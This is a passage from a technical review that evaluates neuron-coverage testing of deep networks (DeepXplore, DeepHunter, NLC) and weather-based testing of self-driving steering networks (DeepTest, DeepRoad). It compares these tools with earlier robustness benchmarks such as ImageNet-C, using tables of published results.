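The first term falls as the network moves towards a wrong answer, and the second keeps the change small. In the third, out_l is the outputs of all the neurons in layer l, U is the uniform distribution, and D measures how far the outputs are from U. A larger λ spreads activity more evenly across the layer, which pushes more neurons over the coverage threshold. Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary attack, so this design includes the control that many other experiments lack.

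The team generated 2,095 test suites of 100 pictures each. They used eight networks: four for digits, two for small colour photographs and two for steering. They calculated the correlation between a suite's coverage and the attack's success rate for each combination of the eight networks, two attacks and four coverage thresholds, which gave 64 results.

| Property of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation of any strength |
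|---|---|---|
| Defects found (attack success) | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the pictures | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread over predicted labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

These columns use different standards, which makes coverage look worse than it was. For defects, 23 correlations were positive, counting weak ones, and only one was strongly negative (−0.83). That one came from a threshold of zero, which Harel-Canada and colleagues consider unsuitable for comparisons because ordinary pictures already activate most neurons at that level. On one photograph classifier, ResNet56, five of the eight correlations were moderately positive, between 0.52 and 0.59. Overall, coverage had no consistent relation to the attack's success, and a tester could not have known in advance which network it would help on.

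The effect of the added coverage term is clearer. It lowered the attack's average success rate from 65% with λ = 0 to 53% with λ = 1 and 35% with λ = 100,000. This is unsurprising, since adding a second goal to an optimiser makes it do worse on the first. DeepXplore also found fewer disagreements with a coverage term.

The result on naturalness needs careful reading, because Harel-Canada and colleagues measured it with two automatic scores and had no people judge the pictures. One score compares the generated pictures statistically with the originals and counts a smaller distance as more natural, so a photograph with realistic fog would also score as less natural. The scores do show that raising coverage tended to move the pictures further from ordinary ones, as did the greater distances in DeepXplore's experiment. Harel-Canada and colleagues also found that some labels go with higher coverage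 by default, so the coverage term biased the networks' answers towards those labels.

Both attacks search for small changes, so this experiment could not have produced images such as a car in the rain or a clown with a red nose. The team also used a very strict definition of failure for the steering networks, dividing steering angles into 2-degree bands and counting any angle in the wrong band as a defect. Harel-Canada and colleagues warned against making coverage the goal of test generation, but did not call it useless. They pointed out that researchers had also failed to find a clear correlation between code coverage and defects in ordinary software.

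Coverage did slightly better on language models. Ren and colleagues produced more adversarial samples when they used coverage to choose which changes to make to a text. The gain was 4.56% according to their abstract and 3.35% according to their introduction. Either gain is small for a method that must record the outputs of a very large number of neurons.

### DeepHunter against PGD

DeepHunter uses feedback from coverage, rather than gradients, to guide its changes to a picture. It can alter the picture's brightness, contrast, blur or noise, or shift, scale, shear or rotate it. Yan and colleagues used DeepHunter and PGD to generate 1,000 pictures each for eight networks and counted how many each network got wrong.

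| Network | DeepHunter | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, digits | 92.5% | 100% |
| LeNet-4, digits | 90.0% | 100% |
| LeNet-5, digits | 84.3% | 100% |
| VGG-16, small photographs | 94.4% | 88.7% |
| ResNet-20, small photographs | 94.4% | 99.8% |
| House numbers, network 1 | 61.7% | 100% |
| House numbers, network 2 | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| House numbers, network 3 | 64.4% | 100% |

PGD did better on seven of the eight networks and made much smaller changes. On house numbers, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.031 for PGD and about 0.7 for DeepHunter. Yan and colleagues took this to suggest that PGD's images were better, but acknowledged that the measure is a poor fit for DeepHunter. Shifting a white digit sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white, which is almost the largest change possible, but anyone can still read the digit.

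By the standard of this inquiry's first question, many of DeepHunter's pictures were therefore outside the small-perturbation set. Pei and colleagues had retrained networks on DeepXplore's pictures just to compare accuracy, but Yan and colleagues used retraining to test whether the failures also differed in kind. They retrained each network on either DeepHunter's pictures or PGD's, then tested it on both. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points. It omits VGG-16 because its retraining on DeepHunter's pictures failed, leaving it 10% accurate even on ordinary photographs.

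| Network | DeepHunter pictures, after DeepHunter training | DeepHunter pictures, after PGD training | PGD pictures, after DeepHunter training | PGD pictures, after PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | +2.4 | +3.4 | 0 | +19.2 |
| LeNet-4 | +2.3 | +1.1 | 0 | +9.6 |
| LeNet-5 | +1.1 | +0.2 | 0 | +30.3 |
| ResNet-20 | +1.4 | −1.7 | +0.1 | +36.6 |
| House numbers 1 | +6.9 | −4.8 | 0 | +46.6 |
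| House numbers 2 | +5.9 | −4.8 | +0.1 | +44.6 |
| House numbers 3 | +5.1 | −5.2 | +1.1 | +50.6 |

Training on DeepHunter's pictures gave almost no protection against PGD. PGD training helped a little on DeepHunter's digits but made the networks worse on DeepHunter's house numbers, by about as much as on ordinary house numbers. DeepHunter and PGD therefore found largely separate weaknesses. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that a coverage-guided tool found something other than standard adversarial examples. The gains from training on DeepHunter's pictures were modest, though, partly because the digit networks already got about 88% to 90% of these test pictures right.

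In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated the study with a larger network and higher-resolution pictures. They confirmed that the gradient attacks were more effective. They also limited the coverage-guided tool to changes that a gradient method could make, and adversarial training still did not fix the failures the tool found. This ruled out the explanation that adversarial training missed those failures because the tool made changes a gradient method could not.

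These results do not show that coverage was responsible, because Yan and colleagues did not run DeepHunter's changes without the coverage feedback. DeepHunter also differs from PGD in the changes it may make and how it searches, as well as in what guides the search. A tool that rotates and blurs pictures at random might expose the same weaknesses.

Yan and colleagues looked for a link between coverage and the quality of the resulting network. Starting from the original training set, they added 250 adversarial pictures at a time, choosing those that raised coverage most, and retrained the network at each of ten steps. Coverage rose throughout, but none of their measures of robustness improved steadily, and the correlations between the two were mostly weak. They cite a 2019 study by Dong and colleagues that also found only a limited correlation. A separate study by Ming Yan and colleagues (2020,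 revised 2023) was somewhat more positive. It found that structural and non-structural coverage criteria complement each other, and identified practical situations in which testers could use them.

### Coverage and natural errors

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2021) used ordinary labelled pictures that a network got wrong instead of adversarial examples. There was therefore no doubt about whether the labels still applied, and no optimiser had chosen the inputs.

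They also objected to counting every wrong answer as a separate defect. If a network misreads fifty sevens because they all have a bar through the stem, those fifty errors come from one problem. The team therefore grouped similar errors and treated each group as one fault. A separate network turned each picture into 512 numbers describing its visual features. The researchers added the correct label and the wrong answer, then used a clustering program to form the groups. This gave between 85 and 187 groups for each of six combinations of network and dataset.

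To check whether the pictures in a group shared a cause, they retrained two networks on 85% of the group and tested them on the rest, repeating this for each of the ten largest groups. On average, the retrained networks got 67% and 69% of the held-out pictures right, but only 28% and 30% of the pictures in other groups. The pictures in a group therefore seem to share a cause, though the grouping isn't perfect.

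The main experiment drew 60 random sets of test pictures at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000. For each set the researchers counted the faults it exposed and measured its coverage under seven criteria. They also measured its geometric diversity,

$$G(S)=\det\!\big(V_S V_S^{\mathsf T}\big),$$

where each row of V_S holds the visual features of one picture in the set S. The determinant is the squared volume that these rows span. Two nearly identical pictures span almost no area, while two very different ones span a lot.

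Aghababaeyan and colleagues measured how diversity and neuron coverage correlated with faults on four combinations of network and dataset, covering digits, clothes and small photographs. The rank correlation between diversity and faults was between 0.25 and 0.39 at every test set size, while for plain neuron coverage it ranged from −0.22 to 0.29. Across all seven coverage criteria, only about one in ten results was statistically significant, and a couple of those were negative. They concluded that coverage is not a reliable guide to faults when the test inputs are natural images.

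Their case for diversity is weaker than their case against coverage. Even a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in rank. The diversity score also uses the same kind of visual features as the fault groups, which may give it an advantage. The researchers checked for a related problem by clustering all the test pictures, whether classified correctly or not, and found that sets with pictures from more clusters did not expose more faults. The digit networks were also unusually inaccurate, at 84.5% and 87.9%, whereas DeepXplore's were above 98%.

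Still, this study answers the main objection to the others, because coverage performed poorly even when the defects were real errors on real pictures. However, the experiment used coverage to choose among existing pictures, whereas a tool such as DeepHunter uses it to create new ones. None of these studies compared natural failures from the same picture generator with and without coverage guidance.

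### NLC and the purpose of a coverage measure

The most developed reply from the defenders is that the early criteria were badly designed. Yuan and colleagues made this case in 2023 with a criterion called NLC, short for NeuraL Coverage. They objected that a threshold throws away most of the information in a neuron's output and that counting neurons separately ignores how they work together. NLC instead measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary and how strongly they vary together:

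$$\mathrm{NLC}=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}\big|\mathrm{cov}(o_i,o_j)\big| .$$

Here m_l is the number of neurons in layer l, and cov(o_i, o_j) is the covariance of the outputs of neurons i and j over the test set. For a single neuron, this is the variance of its output.

Yuan and colleagues also used a better control than DeepGauge had. Sets of successful adversarial examples scored higher than the ordinary test set on NLC, but also on many older criteria. The researchers then applied adversarial changes to 1,000 pictures without altering the network's answers. They thought these pictures should score lower than the full set of 10,000 ordinary ones, and only NLC ranked them that way. This suggested that the older criteria were responding to the adversarial pattern in the pixels, whether or not it caused an error.

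Kim and colleagues disputed both the criterion and the test in their 2026 review. Their first objection is that NLC can fall when a tester adds inputs. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the suite. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any input that would lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the inputs. The value rises from 25 to 62.5 if the tests with +5 and −5 come first, but stays at 100 if they come last.

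The effect is smaller with real test sets, but still present. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same pictures 20 times, the gap between the highest and lowest NLC values was 0.84% to 4.22% on small photographs and 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so NLC reflects very little of the other layers. Testers also cannot use NLC to decide when to stop, because it has no maximum.

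They object to the ranking test because pictures that almost cause an error can be good tests, since a slightly different network might fail on them. They built 101 faulty versions of a network for small photographs by introducing mistakes that developers typically make. The ordinary test set exposed 44 of them, and a set of pictures with harmless adversarial changes exposed 46. The difference is too small to show that the altered pictures are better tests, but it counts against assuming that they are worse.

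This rests on a more general argument that coverage and fault-finding are different things. A single test can crash a program while running only a small part of its code, and a set of routine tests can run nearly all of the code without finding a bug. Similarly, a collection of adversarial examples can cause many failures and still leave most of a network's ordinary behaviour untested. Coverage is supposed to show developers what they haven't tried yet, so on this view a poor correlation with attack success was the wrong reason to reject it.

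The argument is sound, but accepting it means giving up the claim that high coverage explains the failures the tools found. A record of untested regions is useful only if those regions correspond to behaviour that matters, and the evidence from natural pictures gives little reason to think they do. Kim and colleagues did not dispute the part of the NLC study that used the criterion to guide the generation of new inputs, and they called its design sound. They recommended more experiments of that type, judged by real or deliberately introduced faults, but there is not yet a comprehensive collection of real faults in neural networks.

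## DeepTest and DeepRoad: rain, fog and snow on steering networks

A testing tool can find something other than adversarial examples if it is built to change pictures in other ways, whatever guides its search. DeepTest is the strongest early candidate. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), including two of DeepXplore's makers, built it to test networks that steer a car from camera pictures, and its changes include adding fog and rain. It needs only one network because it compares the network's steering angle with the angle recorded for the same frame.

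### Nine changes to a road picture

| Change | What DeepTest does |
|---|---|
| Brightness | adds 10 to 100 to every pixel value |
| Contrast | multiplies every pixel value by 1.2 to 3 |
| Blur | applies one of four kinds of filter |
| Translation | moves the picture 10 to 100 pixels along both axes |
| Scaling | enlarges the picture 1.5 to 6 times |
| Horizontal shear | slants the picture by a factor of 0.1 to 1 |
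| Rotation | turns the picture by 3° to 30° |
| Fog and rain | lays an artificial effect over the picture |

Tian and colleagues cite Photoshop tutorials for both weather effects. Most of the image changes fall far outside the small-perturbation set. For instance, adding 100 to pixel values that run from 0 to 255 is a change of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some changes produce pictures that a car's camera would rarely record, such as a road tilted by 30° or enlarged six times. The brightness changes only lighten the image, so they do not imitate dusk or night.

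Neuron coverage guides the choice of combinations. The search starts with a stack of seed pictures and works as follows:

1. The tool takes a picture from the stack and picks two changes, each with a random strength. It prefers a change that has already raised coverage for this picture and otherwise picks at random.
2. It applies both changes and runs the network.
3. If the new picture activates a neuron that no earlier picture activated, the tool keeps it as a test, puts it on the stack for further changes, and remembers the two changes as promising.
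4. If not, the tool counts a failed attempt. After too many failures it moves on to the next picture.

DeepTest searches only for image changes that activate new neurons, whereas DeepXplore also uses derivatives to search for wrong answers. The DeepTest team checked the steering angles after the search, which used only the seven simple changes, and applied fog and rain separately.

### The steering relation

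Tian and colleagues tied the permitted deviation in steering to the network's ordinary error. A test passes if

$$(\hat\theta_i-\theta_{ti})^2 \;\leq\; \lambda\, MSE_{orig} .$$

Here θ̂ᵢ is the recorded angle for frame i, and θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the changed frame. MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the original frames, which is the average squared difference between its angle and the recorded one. The tester chooses λ. Angles run from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25°.

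The network Chauffeur has a listed error of 0.06. If the recorded angle for a frame is 0.20 (5°) and Chauffeur outputs 0.70 (17.5°) once the frame has fog, the squared deviation is 0.50² = 0.25. That counts as an error with λ = 4, where the limit is 4 × 0.06 = 0.24, but passes with λ = 5, where the limit is 0.30.

At λ = 5, Chauffeur may therefore deviate by up to 13.7° from the recorded angle. The limit is 12.5° for Rambo, which has a listed error of 0.05, and 17.7° for Epoch, which has a listed error of 0.10. The least accurate network gets the most lenient test, so the counts for different networks are not directly comparable.

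The limits are also uncertain because the paper's "MSE" figures may actually be root mean squared errors, the measure Udacity used to judge entries in the driving challenge these networks came from. If so, Chauffeur's limit at λ = 5 should be only about 3°.

This is also not quite a metamorphic relation, because it compares the new answer with a label rather than with the network's earlier answer. An unchanged frame can therefore fail the test. If a network's ordinary errors followed a bell curve around zero, about 2.5% of unchanged frames would exceed the limit at λ = 5. However, Tian and colleagues do show that the changes caused most of the error in one large group of failing pictures. The mean squared error in that group was 0.035 for the original frames and 0.41 for the changed ones.

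### What DeepTest found

The number of errors depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Seven simple changes | Fog | Rain | Guided combinations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 | 39,690 |
| 3 | 2,414 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 | 10,279 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 | 6,339 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 | 3,464 |

Tian and colleagues used λ = 5 for their main results. Doubling it removes more than nine-tenths of the rain errors but only about a third of the fog errors, so the fog errors tend to be much larger. At λ = 5 the errors were spread over the three networks like this:

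| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | 0 |
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 |
| Translation | 21 | 35 | 0 |
| Rotation, scaling and shear | 0 | 23 | 23 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Guided combinations | 89 | 65 | 666 |

Almost two-thirds of all the errors come from the Rambo network in fog. The paper's running text swaps the totals for rain and fog, but its two tables agree.

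The low numbers for the simple changes partly reflect a filter. A large rotation can alter the correct steering angle, so Tian and colleagues counted errors from a simple change only if the network's average error over all pictures with that change stayed close to its original error:

$$|MSE_{(trans,param)}-MSE_{org}| \leq \epsilon .$$

DeepTest set ε to 0.03 for the main count. This filter removes many doubtful pictures, but it also removes any change that a network handles badly throughout. If adding 100 to the brightness ruined a network's steering on every frame, the filter would discard all those failures. DeepTest exempted fog and rain, reasonably, because a road keeps its shape in bad weather. Without that exemption, the filter would have removed Epoch's fog errors from the count, since fog raised its error from 0.10 to 0.18.

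The team then checked the reported errors by hand and found 130 cases, about 2%, in which the network's answer was safe. The share was 8% for simple changes, 6% for guided combinations, 3% for rain and under 1% for fog. Tian and colleagues call this check subjective and approximate, and the reviewers had built the tool themselves. Still, a few wrong labels could not explain thousands of fog errors, though the check does not establish whether the fog looked realistic.

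For the retraining experiment, the team added fog and rain to images from a Udacity recording, trained Epoch on its original data plus a random 66% of the altered images, and tested it on the rest.

| Epoch's error | Original pictures | With fog | With rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| After retraining | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Retraining cut Epoch's error in artificial rain by 46%. But consecutive video frames look nearly the same, so a random split puts many near-copies of the test frames in the training set. The retrained network steered better in artificial rain than in clear weather, which suggests that it had learned this recording and this rain effect. A fairer test would have used another road, and preferably real rain.

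### What coverage contributed

Fog and rain images, which were generated without guidance from coverage, produced 5,189 of the 6,339 errors (82%). The retraining experiment used only these images. The released *DeepTest* code keeps the guided search in a separate folder.

The search raised coverage with few pictures. For Chauffeur's image-processing part, 254 guided pictures activated 88% of the neurons, while 7,000 unguided pictures from the same 100 seeds activated 75%. For Epoch, 221 guided pictures activated 51%, and the 7,000 unguided ones activated 41%. But each unguided picture had only one change, while the guided ones had at least two, so random combinations of changes might raise coverage just as much.

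The guided search also produced errors at a high rate. It generated 1,339 pictures for the three networks in the coverage experiment, and if the 820 errors came from those pictures, 61% of the pictures caused an error. But the search can change a picture repeatedly, and the results were not filtered. After several rounds of enlarging, tilting and shifting, a frame may no longer show where the road goes. The team also reported no error count for random combinations for comparison.

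Tian and colleagues justified using coverage by reporting that it was "strongly associated" with the diversity of inputs and outputs. But the rank correlation between coverage and steering angle was 0.78 for Epoch, −0.10 for Chauffeur and −0.11 for Rambo, so coverage was only weakly related to steering angle in two of the three networks.

### DeepRoad's snow and rain

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) argued in *DeepRoad* that DeepTest's simulated weather was unrealistic. Its fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with smoke, although real fog hides distant things more than near ones. Its rain was a set of lines drawn over the picture, although real rain also wets the camera or windscreen and blurs the view. They concluded that a tester could not easily tell whether an error came from the network or from "the inadequacy of the testing technique itself".

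Their tool, DeepRoad, learns the look of the weather from real footage. It uses UNIT, a set of neural networks that translate pictures from one style to another, and trains it on sunny road frames and snowy ones, which need not show the same roads. An encoder E₁ turns a sunny frame x into a list of numbers that should describe the scene without its weather. A generator G₂ turns that list into a snowy picture, so the test picture is

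$$\tau(x)=G_2(E_1(x)).$$

Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated snow images from real ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Training also penalizes changes in a frame that is converted to snow and back, which should keep the road in place.

The footage had little variety, since all 1,000 snow frames came from one YouTube video of a drive in Greenville, North Carolina, and all 1,000 rain frames came from another, titled "Rain on a car roof 1 hour ASMR".

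DeepRoad then compares the network's steering angle for each sunny frame with its angle for the translated one, and counts an inconsistency when the two differ by more than a fixed bound. It doesn't use labels or neuron coverage. The tests used two sunny Udacity recordings with 20,826 frames in total.

| Weather | Network | Over 10° | Over 20° | Over 30° | Over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
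| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Autumn and Chauffeur had both ranked above Rwightman in Udacity's challenge, but Rwightman was by far the steadiest in the generated weather. The ranking on ordinary test data evidently did not predict how well these networks would perform when conditions changed, which is useful to know even if the exact counts are unreliable.

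Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no good standard for realism and printed examples for readers to judge. They also warn that the translator may drop objects such as trees or cars. If a car ahead disappears, the correct steering angle might change.

### Networks that compare frames

The Rambo network accounts for 77% of DeepTest's errors at λ = 5, and the Autumn network for 72% of DeepRoad's inconsistencies over 10°. Both networks use changes between frames. Rambo takes the differences among three consecutive frames as its input, and Autumn first computes optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the scene moves from one frame to the next.

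The tests themselves may therefore have caused many of these failures. DeepRoad translates each frame separately. If it renders the snow on the road a little differently each time, the surface flickers in a way that looks like motion to Autumn. Snow lying on a real road does not flicker. DeepTest's fog could disturb Rambo similarly if it varied between frames. Flicker might also explain why all of Autumn's 5,279 inconsistencies in rain exceeded 40°, since ordinary sensitivity to rain should produce some smaller deviations too. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that Autumn did badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. A tester could separate the two explanations by keeping the artificial weather consistent across frames.

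The results for Chauffeur are more convincing because both teams tested it. It made 650 errors with DeepTest's drawn rain at λ = 5 and 710 with DeepRoad's translated rain at the 10° bound. The similarity of these counts means little because the teams used different rules for counting errors. But Chauffeur made hundreds of errors under each of two very different imitations of rain, which makes a real weakness in rain more likely.

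### How new the failures were

Rain was known to be a problem for self-driving cars before DeepTest and DeepRoad. Tian and colleagues list a car that crashed in the rain during a Hyundai competition in 2014, and by 2016 engineers had simulated falling rain to test car cameras. The Udacity recordings that Zhang and colleagues list, including 33,805 training frames, all show sunny conditions. A network trained to steer only on such frames is likely to do worse in snow.

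The measurements on steering networks seem to have been new. *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (Machiraju and Balasubramanian, 2020) described earlier efforts to test such networks in different weather as limited, and discussed only DeepTest and DeepRoad. Both authors work in computer vision, so the two tools received some recognition from outside software engineering.

Their own method turns fog into an attack. They trained an image translator on sunny road frames and about 3,700 photographs of real fog from around Zurich, and added a term that rewards it for changing the steering angle:

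$$L_{total}=(1-\alpha)\,L_{CycleGAN}+\alpha\big(\theta-|N(\phi(x))-N(x)|\big).$$

L_CycleGAN is the translator's usual training error, φ(x) is the foggy version of frame x, and N is the steering network. θ is the minimum deviation the attacker wants, and α sets the balance between realism and attack. The resulting fog changed the steering angle by nearly one radian on average, or almost 60°.

Machiraju and Balasubramanian call such pictures adversarial because a person would steer the same way in both versions. DeepTest's fog errors fit that broad definition but not the usual one, since the change is large and no optimiser chose it to cause an error. The difference matters in practice because a failure caused by plain fog could recur on an ordinary foggy morning, while one that depends on a particular pattern of fog might not.

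### Whether real weather causes the same failures

Neither DeepTest nor DeepRoad compared a network's steering in artificial rain with its steering in real rain on the same road. As with DeepXplore, no car was moving, so steering errors could not build up into a crash or be corrected, as they can in later tests with a simulated car. The networks controlled only the steering, while a human driver in fog would also slow down.

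DeepRoad has a second part that rejects pictures too unlike the training data. Zhang and colleagues tried it on real frames from the YouTube videos, and at one threshold it rejected all the rainy frames, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. They deliberately left out generated pictures. Including them would have shown whether DeepRoad's snow resembles real snow by the same measure. The YouTube frames also came from different cameras and places than the training data, so weather may not be the only reason they were rejected.

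The evidence on fog is better, though it comes from a different task. *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data* (2019) describes networks that label the parts of a street scene, trained on artificial fog and tested on real fog. Training on fully synthetic scenes with exact distances gave better results than training on real photographs with fog added from imperfect distance estimates, and using both gave the best results. What networks learn from artificial fog can therefore carry over to real fog, and the result supports Zhang and colleagues' complaint that DeepTest's fog ignored distance. But the study concerns training and doesn't confirm any particular steering failure.

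Later work on rain still relies largely on simulation. *Enhancing autonomous vehicle safety in rain* (2024) reports that in heavy rain the steering network PilotNet failed to respond to bends, and its error was more than twice as large as in light rain. Both the road and the rain came from the driving simulator CARLA. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies weather and camera effects to real pictures to test traffic-light detectors, much as DeepTest did for steering. *FogDrive* (2026) presents a synthetic driving dataset with three densities of fog, and advises users to check any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

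## What robustness researchers found about corruptions without these tools

DeepTest's fog and rain are far outside the small-perturbation set. But by 2017, several computer vision groups had already measured how well classifiers work on blurred, noisy or tilted pictures, without counting neurons or comparing networks. A tool could therefore find failures other than adversarial examples that were still not new to robustness research.

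### Blur, noise and tilted pictures before 2017

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, measured how far they had to shift, rotate or resize a picture before a classifier changed its answer. Their score for a classifier f on a picture I is

$$\Delta(I;f)=\min_{\tau}\frac{d(e,\tau)}{\|I\|}\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(I_\tau)\neq f(I).$$

Here τ is a combination of shift, rotation and scaling, I_τ is the picture after that change, and e is the transformation that leaves the picture unchanged. The distance d adds up how much the picture's appearance changes on the way from e to τ. Fawzi and Frossard related this score to the 2013 work on adversarial examples, which looked for the smallest change to the pixels instead of the smallest geometric change.

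Their program starts from the unchanged picture and works outwards through a grid of combinations, always trying the smallest remaining change next, until the classifier's answer changes. This automatic search for failures was published two years before DeepXplore and succeeded on every picture they tried. For many small colour photographs, a person could hardly tell the altered picture from the original. The scores also distinguished between classifiers that ordinary tests could not tell apart. Two digit classifiers with error rates of 0.7% and 0.8% scored 1.7 and 2.1 for shifts, where a higher score means more tolerance. DeepRoad's results on steering networks showed something similar three years later.

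In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2016) tested four classifiers, including VGG-16, which DeepXplore later tested too. They used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. At the second-highest noise level, average accuracy fell below 20%, although people could still easily recognise the pictures. Compression and low contrast had little effect except at extreme levels. Dodge and Karam also argued that a network in practical use is unlikely to be given carefully chosen adversarial noise and much more likely to be given a poor picture. A year later, Pei and colleagues gave a similar reason for building DeepXplore.

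In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) measured how much accuracy networks lost to several kinds of blur. They tried to recover it by training VGG-16 for three more passes on a mixture of sharp and out-of-focus photographs. The table shows how often the correct label was among the network's five most confident answers.

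| Test photographs | Original network | After training with out-of-focus pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| Strongly out of focus | 61.0% | 87.0% |
| Blurred by camera shake | 69.0% | 80.8% |
| Blurred by sideways motion | 83.3% | 80.7% |

Most of the loss therefore came from the training data, which contained few blurred pictures. The repair also worked on camera shake but not on sideways motion. The network's confidence scores were also much lower on blurred pictures, whereas networks can give adversarial examples high scores. A system could catch many failures from blur by checking for low scores, and could then, for example, ask the user for another photograph.

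### Rotations, shifts and ten random tries

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (December 2017), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues tested classifiers on pictures rotated by up to 30° and shifted by up to about 10% of their width and height. They credited Fawzi and Frossard with first observing that such changes mislead neural networks. DeepTest had used the same maximum rotation on road pictures a few months earlier.

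Engstrom and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the rotation and shift. The gradient search takes 200 steps, and the full grid tries 775 combinations. These are the accuracies from a revised version of their paper:

| Choice of rotation and shift | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10, small colour photographs | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One at random | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
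| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten at random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst on the full grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On all three datasets, ten random tries at rotating the picture caused more errors than 200 steps of gradient search. The network's error rises and falls irregularly as the picture turns, so a gradient search gets stuck on a small peak. At almost the same time as the robustness researchers, the software engineers who built DeepXplore showed the same for brightness with another tool, VeriVis.

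The random tries also show how much pictures differ in sensitivity. If a random change caused the network to misclassify every CIFAR-10 picture equally often, only 0.609¹⁰, or 0.7%, of the pictures would be classified correctly in all ten tries, but 20% were.

Rotating a picture can push part of it out of the frame, which might explain some of the errors. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues put the CIFAR-10 pictures on a larger black background, so that nothing was cut off, and retrained the network. The full grid still reduced accuracy to 6.6%.

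Training against small pixel changes gave little or no protection. On the full grid of rotations and shifts, an adversarially trained network got 6.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures right, compared with 2.8% for an ordinary network. On digits, the adversarially trained network did worse, getting 1.2% right compared with 26.0% for the ordinary one. Yan and colleagues' retraining experiment later showed a similar separation between DeepHunter's failures and those caused by small pixel changes. But DeepHunter also rotates and shifts pictures, and Engstrom and colleagues had already found that type of weakness without using a coverage measure.

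Some failures can be found without a search. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), Azulay and Weiss applied the same imperceptible one-pixel change to every picture, which changed the networks' answers about 30% of the time. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) reports that turning an object by as little as 8° can make a classifier misidentify it.

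Later networks still had this weakness. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed how leading models of the time represented about 40% of test pictures. They proposed a method of choosing which part of the picture to give the model, which reduced the share of pictures on which such a shift could mislead it to under 5% but lowered accuracy by 1%. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that small networks also lose accuracy steadily as pictures are rotated by up to 20°.

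### ImageNet-C

Before 2018, each group chose its own distortions and strengths, so nobody could compare results across papers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, proposed a fixed set of altered photographs called ImageNet-C. They replaced that paper in March 2019 with *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which describes 15 kinds of corruption:

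| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

A program applies each of 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to the ImageNet validation photographs, producing 75 altered versions of the set. Where possible, it varies the corruption between photographs, for example by generating different fog for each one. Developers are not supposed to train or tune their networks on these corruptions.

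The score compares a network f with AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. If E is the share of wrong answers at severity s, the corruption error for corruption c is

$$CE_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}.$$

Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the result. Hendrycks and Dietterich average the ratios over all 15 corruptions and report this mean corruption error (mCE) as a percentage.

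In fog, for example, AlexNet was wrong on 81.9% of photographs, averaged over the five severities. ResNet-50, a newer network, was wrong on about 54%, so its corruption error for fog is 54/81.9, or 66%. Its 15 corruption errors range from 57% for brightness to 89% for frosted glass, with a mean of 76.7%.

A network can also get a better score just by making fewer mistakes on clean photographs. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts each network's error on clean photographs, which was 23.9% for ResNet-50 and 43.5% for AlexNet. For fog this gives (54 − 23.9)/(81.9 − 43.5), or about 79%. Here are some of ResNet-50's results:

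| Corruption | AlexNet's errors | ResNet-50's errors | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 56.5% | 32% | 57% | 62% |
| Fog | 81.9% | 54% | 66% | 79% |
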